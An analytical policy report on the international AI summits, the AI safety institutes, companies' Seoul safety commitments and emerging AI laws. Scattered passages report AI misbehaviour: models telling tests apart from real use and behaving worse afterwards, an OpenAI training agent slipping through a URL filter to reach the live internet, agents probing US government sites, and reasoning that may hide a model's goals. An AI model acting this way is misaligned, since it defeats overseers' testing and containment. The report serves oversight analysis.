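The leaders' statement a few days later did not mention thresholds. Transformer wrote that Paris had "ignored them entirely", which is true of the statement, but officials were still working on thresholds in Palaiseau. The survey was published in August 2025, six months after the summit it might have informed.

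In January 2026 a British member of parliament asked the technology department whether the government had defined a threshold of dangerous capability that would trigger action. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the reply from a junior minister, Kanishka Narayan. He wrote that four other departments were responsible for defining thresholds for chemical, biological and nuclear harm, and that his own "does not set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in risk domains owned by other departments". He did not say whether any of the four had set one. His department had announced the Seoul agreement, under a heading about nations working together on thresholds for severe risks.

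The texts of 2026 have not revived the work on thresholds. The New Delhi Declaration and the Paris Call contain none, and the leaders who launched the Call for Control referred to capability thresholds without proposing any.

The experts' disagreements would probably have prevented a final agreement by February 2025, but they do not explain why there was no official draft. Ministers had only asked for proposals, and several developers had already set thresholds for themselves despite the same uncertainties. A secretariat instructed to give ministers a text could have produced two or three options from the survey results, though it could not have made France put them on the programme.

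### The International AI Safety Report

The best example of work that continued is the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the available safeguards work. Countries at Bletchley Park agreed to support it. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the writing group, and its AI safety institute provided the secretariat, according to a ministerial letter to parliament from DSIT, the British technology department. The report therefore has a chair who stays in place and an office that works between meetings, both of which the summits lack.

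An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi. Because AI changes a lot in a year, the team also issued two shorter updates in autumn 2025.

About a hundred experts contribute to the report. An advisory panel of government nominees comments on drafts, and the writers also collect comments from companies and civil society, but they decide on the content themselves. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), to which the report is often compared, instead has governments approve its summaries line by line. Bengio's method is faster and prevents governments from weakening findings they dislike, but governments find it harder to ignore a summary after approving every sentence.

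When Bengio presented the draft of the first edition to the OECD's expert group in November 2024, he divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning effects on society as a whole. He said technical methods could reduce these risks, but all the methods had limitations. He traced much of the disagreement among experts to different expectations of how fast AI would advance. The second edition added that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave well in a test and worse afterwards.

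The report makes no policy recommendations, which helps it keep the support of countries that want very different policies. Members of the OECD group thought there should be separate reports on the science and on possible responses. They also thought someone needed to find ways to feed the science into policy, but nobody in the summit series has that job.

Governments have made little visible use of the report at the summits. In Seoul, ministers said they looked forward to the final version before the Paris meeting. It arrived on time, but the organisers put the discussion of it in a back room. The declaration published by the Prime Minister of Canada praises the first two summits and mentions the UN's planned scientific panel, but it does not mention the report. A year later, governments received the second edition and, in the same month, endorsed the New Delhi text, which does not contain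 the word "risk". Officials may well use the report at home. The British minister made it available to legislators by sending it to the chair of the parliamentary science committee and placing copies in the libraries of both houses.

### The AI safety institutes

The AI safety institutes also began at Bletchley Park. At the end of 2024 their international network had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Other countries have similar bodies outside the network. China, for example, has an association that includes several testing centres in Beijing and Shanghai, according to RUSI.

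The national institutes vary greatly in size. The British one is the largest, and in 2025 it reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. At that rate, it spends about as much in a month as Switzerland plans to spend on the Geneva summit. Canada gave its institute 50 million Canadian dollars for five years. The American one started in 2024 with no more than $10 million from Congress, although it could also use staff from the standards agency it belongs to.

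Most institutes need companies' permission to test a model before release. At Bletchley Park, developers agreed to support independent testing of their next models and promised the British institute access before deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024. These arrangements have given testers early access to important models, but an institute without legal powers can do little if a company refuses, offers too little time or withholds the most relevant version. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and to fine a provider that denies it access.

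The two best-known institutes changed their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, within days of the Paris summit, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Critics could reasonably see this as part of the same retreat from "safety" that had changed the names of the summits. The effect on the institutes' work was narrower, and was a greater loss for people worried about discrimination than for those worried about catastrophes. When Britain launched its institute, the UK Government said it would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to loss of control. The renamed body has dropped bias and concentrates on risks with serious security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons. The American centre also kept its tests for cyber and weapons risks, and took on the job of defending American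 companies against foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome.

Narayan, the British minister, said in September 2026 that no country was better placed to test models than Britain, which had done it for three years, but that "testing is good but clearly insufficient" because the risks had grown (Stan (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). He wanted countries to strengthen their defences as well. A test can reveal that a model is good at finding weaknesses in software, for instance, but somebody still has to repair the software in hospitals and power stations.

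### The network and a joint test

The Seoul leaders' statement led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with the United States as chair. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The new name is accurate, because members compare testing methods and have no common power to approve or reject a model.

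One of their joint exercises, led by Singapore's institute, examined whether models are as safe in other languages as in English. The participants named in the results came from every network member except the United States. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including some with a lot of training data, such as English and Mandarin, and some with much less, such as Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, together with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language then reviewed the answers.

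The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The reliability of the AI judge varied too, which is a problem because testers rely on such judges to mark thousands of answers. A country that ran a standard English test, or translated it by machine and let an AI model mark the results, could therefore get a misleading picture of the risks to its citizens. The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture, better-tested instructions for the AI judge and clearer guidelines for the human reviewers.

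These results are modest but useful, and a single institute would have struggled to produce them, since few have staff who can judge answers in both Farsi and Korean. Ministers in Seoul had recognised the need for testing methods that take account of linguistic diversity, so in this case a summit promise led to practical work. The institutes learned how to test models in ten languages, but they did not need a company's permission because the models were open-weight. The exercise therefore did not show whether ten governments could jointly examine an unreleased frontier model, which the more ambitious plans for an international institution would require.

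### How much would exist without the summits?

The British institute would probably exist in some form without the Bletchley summit. It grew out of a government taskforce on frontier AI, and ministers had announced £100 million for that taskforce in April 2023, before they announced the summit. The American institute came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Bletchley Park gave both governments a reason to announce their institutes in the same week, and it let Britain get promises of access from several companies at once. GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* fairly describes the first institutes as having been set up "around Bletchley".

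The summits contributed more to the network. Britain and the United States signed a bilateral agreement on testing in April 2024, and other pairs of countries might have done the same without a summit. Leaders in Seoul turned this into a shared plan. Their declaration, as published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, supported creating or expanding institutes as well as connecting them. Kenya would probably not have been included if countries with large AI industries had only signed agreements with each other.

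Of the summits' results, the International AI Safety Report is the hardest to imagine without Bletchley Park. An international assessment would have come eventually, because other bodies were already working on AI in 2023, including an OECD expert group and a UN advisory body, and the UN has since created its scientific panel. But that panel began its work after two full editions of the report had appeared. A two-year delay would have left governments without a common account of the evidence for most of the time they were negotiating the summit texts.

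## Have companies kept the promises they made in Seoul?

Publishing a safety framework is the Seoul Commitment that companies have kept best, and the easiest to check. Twelve of the 20 companies that signed have published one, including all the leading American developers. Outside assessors have found most of these frameworks vague about when a company would hold back a model, and four of the largest developers have since weakened their promises to hold models back. Even so, OpenAI twice stopped part of the training of its most capable models in 2026 because its safeguards had failed.

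### What the companies promised

The text announced jointly by the UK and South Korea contains eight numbered promises under three "outcomes". The companies said they would publish a safety framework on severe risks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, to show how they had met these promises.

| Outcome | Promise | What each company said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | I | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
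| | II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and monitor how close a model is to them |
| | III | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, including by protecting the weights of unreleased models |
| | IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model |
| | V | Keep investing in its ability to do all of this |
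| Accountability | VI | Follow the first five promises, and assign people and resources to them |
| Transparency | VII | Publish how it is carrying out the promises, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information |
| | VIII | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing its models and its framework |

(A model's weights are the numbers that developers adjust during training. Anyone who steals them has the model.)

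The fourth promise is the strongest. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Because this covers development as well as release, a company might have to stop training a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has stayed below them. The second promise limits this freedom somewhat. Companies should take advice on thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", explain how they chose them, and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, so promising only to avoid "unacceptable" risks would not be enough.

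According to the introduction to the commitments, companies' approaches to all eight promises "may evolve in the future" because the science is still developing, as long as they publicly explain the changes and their reasons. A company can therefore rewrite its rules, even its rule on when to stop, and argue that it is still honouring the commitments.

The companies also affirmed existing good practices, including working towards sharing information, publicly reporting what their models can and cannot do, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

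The Seoul promises were open to doubt from the start. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to let their models be tested before release, but a month before the Seoul summit Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the British institute access. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary promises were enough, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

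### Which companies have published a framework?

Some developers had written their frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023, according to *Published company policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Before the Paris summit, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) presented the 2023 framework as part of the company's progress on its summit promises.

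Most of the others waited until the deadline was close. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, so about 11 of the 20 signatories had published one when the Paris summit opened, counting a draft from xAI. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a framework by November 2025, more than half of them that year.

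Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that tracks AI companies' promises, found that most of the original 16 signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had failed to keep at least one part of the promise. Mistral had published nothing, while Meta had a framework that the group considered incomplete.

The count has hardly changed since. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Six signatories had none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness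 in China* (2025) also found eight signatories without a framework, including all three Chinese companies. In the summer of 2026, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had not published a framework.

Some of the eight could argue that the commitments apply only to frontier models, which they do not build. This is a fair point for Samsung or IBM, but they promised to publish a framework, and a short one could have explained when a future model would need more care. METR has written an example for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier. The argument is weaker for Zhipu and Mistral, which compete to build the most capable general-purpose models they can.

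### How good are the frameworks?

Most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In 2025 several developers added sections on manipulation, misalignment, and models that copy themselves. The frameworks differ in how often companies test their models, how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold, and what the final step is, which might be pausing development or deleting the model's weights.

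*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the paper's ideal framework, a company states the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. It sets a required level of safeguards for each measurable sign of danger, and stops if it cannot reach that level.

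No company came close to a full score. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from not making commitments that at least one other company already makes.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Best practice from any company on each criterion |
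|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, which companies could improve without a scientific breakthrough. They could appoint a risk officer or have auditors check the safety process, as banks do. Yet seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer.

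The low scores on thresholds matter more for the Seoul Commitments. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. For major decisions such as pausing development, most wrote that they "may consider" acting or would act "as appropriate". Outsiders often could not tell whether a company had crossed one of its own thresholds, although the companies had agreed in Seoul that this should be possible.

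Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, and a careful company might have a vague framework. They also thought low scores might be natural in a field that is young compared with industries that have decades of practice. But published frameworks were supposed to let outsiders hold companies to their commitments, and vague wording prevents that even if a company behaves well.

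The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assessed companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. A score of 4 equals an A.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Grade for safety framework | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
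| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | 0.33 |

Whether a company signed in Seoul alone predicts little about its score. Z.ai signed and Alibaba did not, yet their scores are almost identical, and Mistral, which also signed, came last. xAI published a framework but still received a failing overall grade. The reviewers found that it had no procedure connecting its thresholds to decisions about releasing a model, which is what the fourth Seoul promise covers.

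The reviewers also found problems among the highest-ranked companies. No company had run human uplift trials on the models they assessed. These trials measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous, such as planning a biological attack. Almost no company had its safety evaluations independently reviewed. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external tests related to internal use, and it said that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The first Seoul promise mentions assessment "before deploying", but a company can interpret "deploying" as public release, which excludes use by its own staff.

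The overall scores are a rough guide to the Seoul promises because they cover much else, including military work. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, a cause the Future of Life Institute campaigns for. The grades for safety frameworks are more relevant, and both studies found that Anthropic's framework was the best and that even it had serious gaps.

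Companies have done a little better on sharing information with each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum said members had done so. It did not say which members had shared information or what kinds of incident they had reported, so outsiders cannot judge how useful the exchange has been.

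### Google's missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, and labelled it experimental. About three weeks later it issued a short model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. A longer technical report followed at the end of April. In an August open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous safety checks.

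The dispute was mainly about transparency. Google had promised in Seoul to report its models' capabilities and limitations publicly, to publish how it was carrying out its commitments, and to explain what part outsiders played in its assessments. None of these promises has a deadline linked to a model's release. Under the commitments, Google had to assess Gemini before deploying it but could publish the assessment later.

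So Google probably kept to the letter of the commitments, provided it tested the model before release. But for several weeks, the public had to take that on trust while using the model. Calling the release experimental was a poor excuse, since a model can be dangerous whatever its developer calls it. A later agreement could easily fix the problem by requiring the report on the day of release.

### Companies rewrite their frameworks

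OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches "High", the company will not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

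OpenAI's rule for "Critical" models fits the Seoul Commitments well because it covers development. But the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment.

Anthropic has rewritten its policy more often. METR lists four versions up to May 2025 and then version 3.0 in February 2026, and the policy had reached version 3.4 later that year. In the original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.0 replaced this with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors were doing. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

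The same policy became stricter in other ways, with detailed risk tiers, a named officer responsible for it, and outside reviews of the company's risk reports. These measures help with the Seoul promises on accountability and transparency, but they don't replace the promise to stop, because an outside reviewer can confirm that a model is dangerous without having the power to block its release.

Anthropic disputes that it has retreated. In August 2026 it argued that its commitment to scaling AI safely had not changed, and that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The second argument implies that Anthropic is unlikely to need to pause, but it does not explain what the company would do if the safeguards failed while competitors kept developing AI.

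The institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their pause commitments. Under the Seoul text, a company should not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the model's risks below its thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do. A framework that makes stopping depend on rivals is therefore weaker than what the company agreed to in Seoul.

It is harder to say whether this is a breach, because the companies had reserved the right to change their approaches if they publicly explained the changes and their reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders struggled to tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat without a log of changes. A company that loosened its rules without a public explanation did break the Seoul Commitments. If it explained the changes, it may have technically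 kept them, but its promise to stop is much weaker than it was in May 2024.

### OpenAI pauses training

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. At about the same time, the company found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

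OpenAI used the time to isolate models from the internet and extend its monitoring, which had not covered all training runs in which models used tools. Under the new rules, the system should send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

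Part of the system relies on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that research, including some by Anthropic, had shown that this reasoning does not always reveal a model's real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

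On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model the company had placed at that level.

The second pause began less than three weeks later. On 20 September an agent in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filter controlling which internet addresses it could look up, and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any successful attempt. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe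 enough to use. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

OpenAI's wider training pause became public on 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

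This case tested the fourth Seoul promise. OpenAI had a model above its highest cyber threshold and had just learned that one of its main safeguards did not work. Its own framework required adequate safeguards during development, so it had good reason to stop. OpenAI attributed the decision to a failure of its safety case, not to the Seoul Commitments, but stopping was close to what the companies had described in 2024. OpenAI also stopped alone, which was more than the industry had been offering. When the Future of Life Institute published its index in July, companies supported a pause only if their main competitors, including those in China, stopped at the same time.

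The episode also showed how limited such a pause can be. In August OpenAI had said it designed its new controls so that no single compromise would give a model unauthorised access to the internet. A month later, a gap in one filter was apparently enough to allow it. No government or outside body decided whether the repairs were good enough, and OpenAI itself chose to resume on 1 October. The pause lasted less than two weeks, so it does not show what the company would do if a problem took a year to solve and a competitor was about to overtake it.

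OpenAI did tighten its rules afterwards. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It called full safety cases, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, an aspiration for now. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November its frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

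The same month, OpenAI let four outside organisations begin assessments inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets out rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This is a more serious effort to keep the eighth Seoul promise, on involving outsiders, than most companies have made. The assessors can publish their findings, subject to those rules, but OpenAI still decides what to do about them.

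### From promises to law

Two jurisdictions had built safety frameworks into their rules by the end of 2025. The EU AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning severe risks on a large scale. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must comply with the law in some other way.

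California's law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes rules for models they use only internally. New York has since passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and the Future of Life Institute lists one in Illinois.

| | Seoul Commitments | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it | Send it to the AI Office | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
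| Holding back a model | Required if the company cannot keep risks below its own thresholds | Signatories proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable | Only if the company's framework requires it | Only if the company's framework requires it |
| Reporting a serious incident | No deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
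| Maximum fine | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

Only the European fines are large enough to worry a company that spends billions on computing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, Meta declined to sign, and the three Chinese companies in the index have taken no public position. Because Mistral signed, it has to give European officials the kind of document it promised to publish but didn't.

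California and New York now set legal deadlines for companies to report incidents, which go beyond the Seoul Commitments. In the institute's survey, OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to notify any external body of an incident. In its framework, Google says only that it will "aim to share" information with governments if a model poses a serious danger to the public.

But the American definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but it covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control only if they cause death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agent hurt no one when it reached the internet on 20 September, so the company might not have had to report the incident unless the agent's behaviour counted as that kind of deception.

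SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues noted that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A firm promise to stop training therefore creates much more legal risk than a promise to consider stopping. Regulators could avoid this by specifying what a framework must contain, as the European code partly does.

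OpenAI now separates what the law requires of it from what it promises voluntarily. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European requirements. When announcing it, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Having separate documents makes it easier to see which rules a company must follow and which it can drop without breaking the law.

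As these laws came to cover severe risk, the companies' summit promises shifted to other subjects. Leading developers made two promises in New Delhi, on usage data and on testing in more languages, and neither sets a threshold or gives a reason to hold back a model. Companies also have so much freedom in how they test that it would be difficult to show that one had broken a promise.

### Did Seoul cause the laws?

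The Seoul summit was at most one cause of the safety frameworks and laws that followed it. EU negotiators had agreed on the main content of the AI Act in December 2023, five months before the summit. In February 2024, a Californian senator introduced a bill requiring safety protocols, which the governor later vetoed. METR had proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies also made voluntary promises to the White House that year on testing, security and public trust. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the 15 companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues.

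The summit helped make it normal for large developers to have a safety framework. The rush of publications in February 2025 is good evidence of this, because no law required Amazon, Microsoft or Meta to publish a framework that month. By the time California passed SB 53 in September 2025, most of the companies it covered already had one, which made it harder for them to call the law's requirement for a framework impractical.

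The law would probably have led companies to produce many of the same documents a year or so later. According to the Future of Life Institute, several companies expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. When companies such as Zhipu and Mistral ignored the Seoul deadline, nothing in the summit process made them publish frameworks.

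## What does it mean to call safety and innovation complementary?

A politician who calls AI safety and innovation complementary may mean that a country can have both, that each makes the other more valuable, or that safety laws help companies innovate. A person can believe one of these claims without believing the others, and each needs different evidence.

Two goals are compatible if people can reach both, though pursuing one may mean giving up some of the other. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, assumed only this when he asked for equal weight on development and safety, as 尚 and 谭 reported from the Security Council. Two goals are complementary if more of one makes the other more valuable, which is a stronger claim. Good brakes, for example, are more useful on a fast car than on a slow one, and few people would buy a very fast car without them. The claim that safety regulation complements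 innovation goes further. Even if brakes are useful, a law that requires a brake test every year makes sense only if the tests find bad brakes and cost less than the crashes they prevent.

Governments often switch between these claims. Leaders at the AI Seoul Summit called safety and innovation "inter-related", then in the same declaration advocated governance frameworks that would create "a virtuous cycle" between human creativity and AI. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that people could truly obtain AI's great benefits only once regulation was in place. Taken literally, this is wrong, because about a billion people already use AI and most countries have few rules on frontier models. He may have meant that the largest benefits are still to come and will need rules, which is a more plausible claim but harder to test.

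The word "innovation" is also ambiguous. It can mean how fast developers build more capable models, how many new products companies sell, or how much people's lives improve. A two-week pause in training delays the next model but may not change how many hospitals use AI that year.

### A worked example

Suppose a company sells an AI product and can do two kinds of work on it. Capability work lets the product do more, and safety work makes it less likely to cause harm. The table gives the product's value to the company before subtracting the cost of either kind of work.

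| | Without safety work | With safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Without capability work | 10 | 11 |
| With capability work | 14 | 20 |

The two are complementary if adding safety brings a larger gain when capability is higher. Safety adds 1 to the basic product (11 − 10) and 6 to the capable one (20 − 14), so they are complementary here. This is plausible for real products. Few customers would pay much for safeguards on a chatbot that tells jokes, but customers might pay a lot for safeguards on an agent that can spend their money.

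The same is true the other way round. Capability work adds 4 to an unsafe product and 9 to a safe one. If that work cost 7, the company would do it only on a product that was already safe, so safety would lead directly to more innovation. This could happen when someone else pays for the safety work, for example when a government institute publishes a testing method that any developer can use.

If the product with both safety and capability were worth only 14.5, safety would add 0.5 to the capable product, less than it adds to the basic one. The two would still be compatible, since the company could have both, but they would not be complementary.

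Safety work can complement innovation and still be too expensive. If it costs a company 8 and gains it 6, the company will not do it. The 8 could also be lost earnings, such as from an eight-month delay to a product that earns 1 a month.

Now suppose that safety work on the capable product also saves people outside the company from a loss of 5. They might be victims of fraud, or patients at a hospital whose computers an agent would otherwise have broken into. The work is then worth 11 in total and costs 8, so society would gain 3, but the company would still lose 2. Gaps of this kind are a good reason for the British government's warning that it cannot rely on technology companies to police their own systems (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister warns tech giants cannot be trusted to police themselves*).

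A government could close the gap by requiring the safety work, making the company pay for the harm it causes to others, or offering a subsidy of a little more than 2. The Paris Call, which the Dutch government published as the "Paris Declaration on AI safety and security", says that "clear incentives" could encourage companies to prioritise safety from the design phase onwards, but it does not choose any particular incentive.

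Society gains only 3 from the work, though, so a badly designed law could easily do more harm than good. If complying with the law took another 4 in paperwork, society would be 1 worse off than with no law. If the company spent the 8 on procedures that made nothing safer, society would lose all 8. So proving that safety and capability are complementary does not show that safety regulation helps.

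### Why safety might help innovation

Politicians most often argue that people will use AI widely only if they trust it, and will trust it more if it is safe. The governments that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, including the United States, agreed that secure and trustworthy AI is "foundational to building trust and maximising societal and economic benefits", according to Dawn. The governments and companies that signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026 wanted independent evaluation partly to "enable wider adoption of AI". Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, told a meeting in New Delhi that even the most powerful tools would struggle to gain broad adoption without public trust, according to *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (Digital Watch, 2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has made public confidence one of four "guardrails" he wants other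 countries to agree on, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), António Guterres told the Security Council in November that the technologies people trust most, such as aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, earned that trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account". In his view, trust requires both a safe product and somebody outside the company who can enforce safety.

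Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) give the fullest version of the trust argument for poorer countries in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, a commentary for Brookings, an American think tank. Their example is M-PESA, a Kenyan service for sending money by phone. They argue that its institutional backing and strong security reassured users, and that the wide adoption that followed transformed the economy. M-PESA is a good example of security making a new product more valuable, but it was also convenient for people without bank accounts, and the commentary does not separate the two effects.

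Wiaterek and colleagues also write that public trust in AI is already high in these countries. If so, more safety work might win few new users there, although it could keep people from losing trust after a bad experience. People can also trust an unsafe product if they like it and nothing has gone wrong yet. The best evidence would come from how customers choose between similar products when they can see how safe each one is. If they choose the safer product, or pay more for it, the argument is right. If unsafe products spread just as fast, trust gives companies little reason to invest in safety.

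Companies are reluctant to invest if they don't know what the law will require. Signatories of the Paris Declaration agreed on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", and Wiaterek and colleagues argue that stable rules attract foreign investment to poorer countries.

This argument supports clear rules rather than strict ones. A government that promised never to regulate AI would also be predictable, if investors believed it. Supporters of the argument could reply that investors wouldn't believe the promise, because a serious accident would force any government to act. To test the argument, researchers would need to separate clarity from strictness, for example by checking whether investment rises when a regulator explains an existing duty without changing it.

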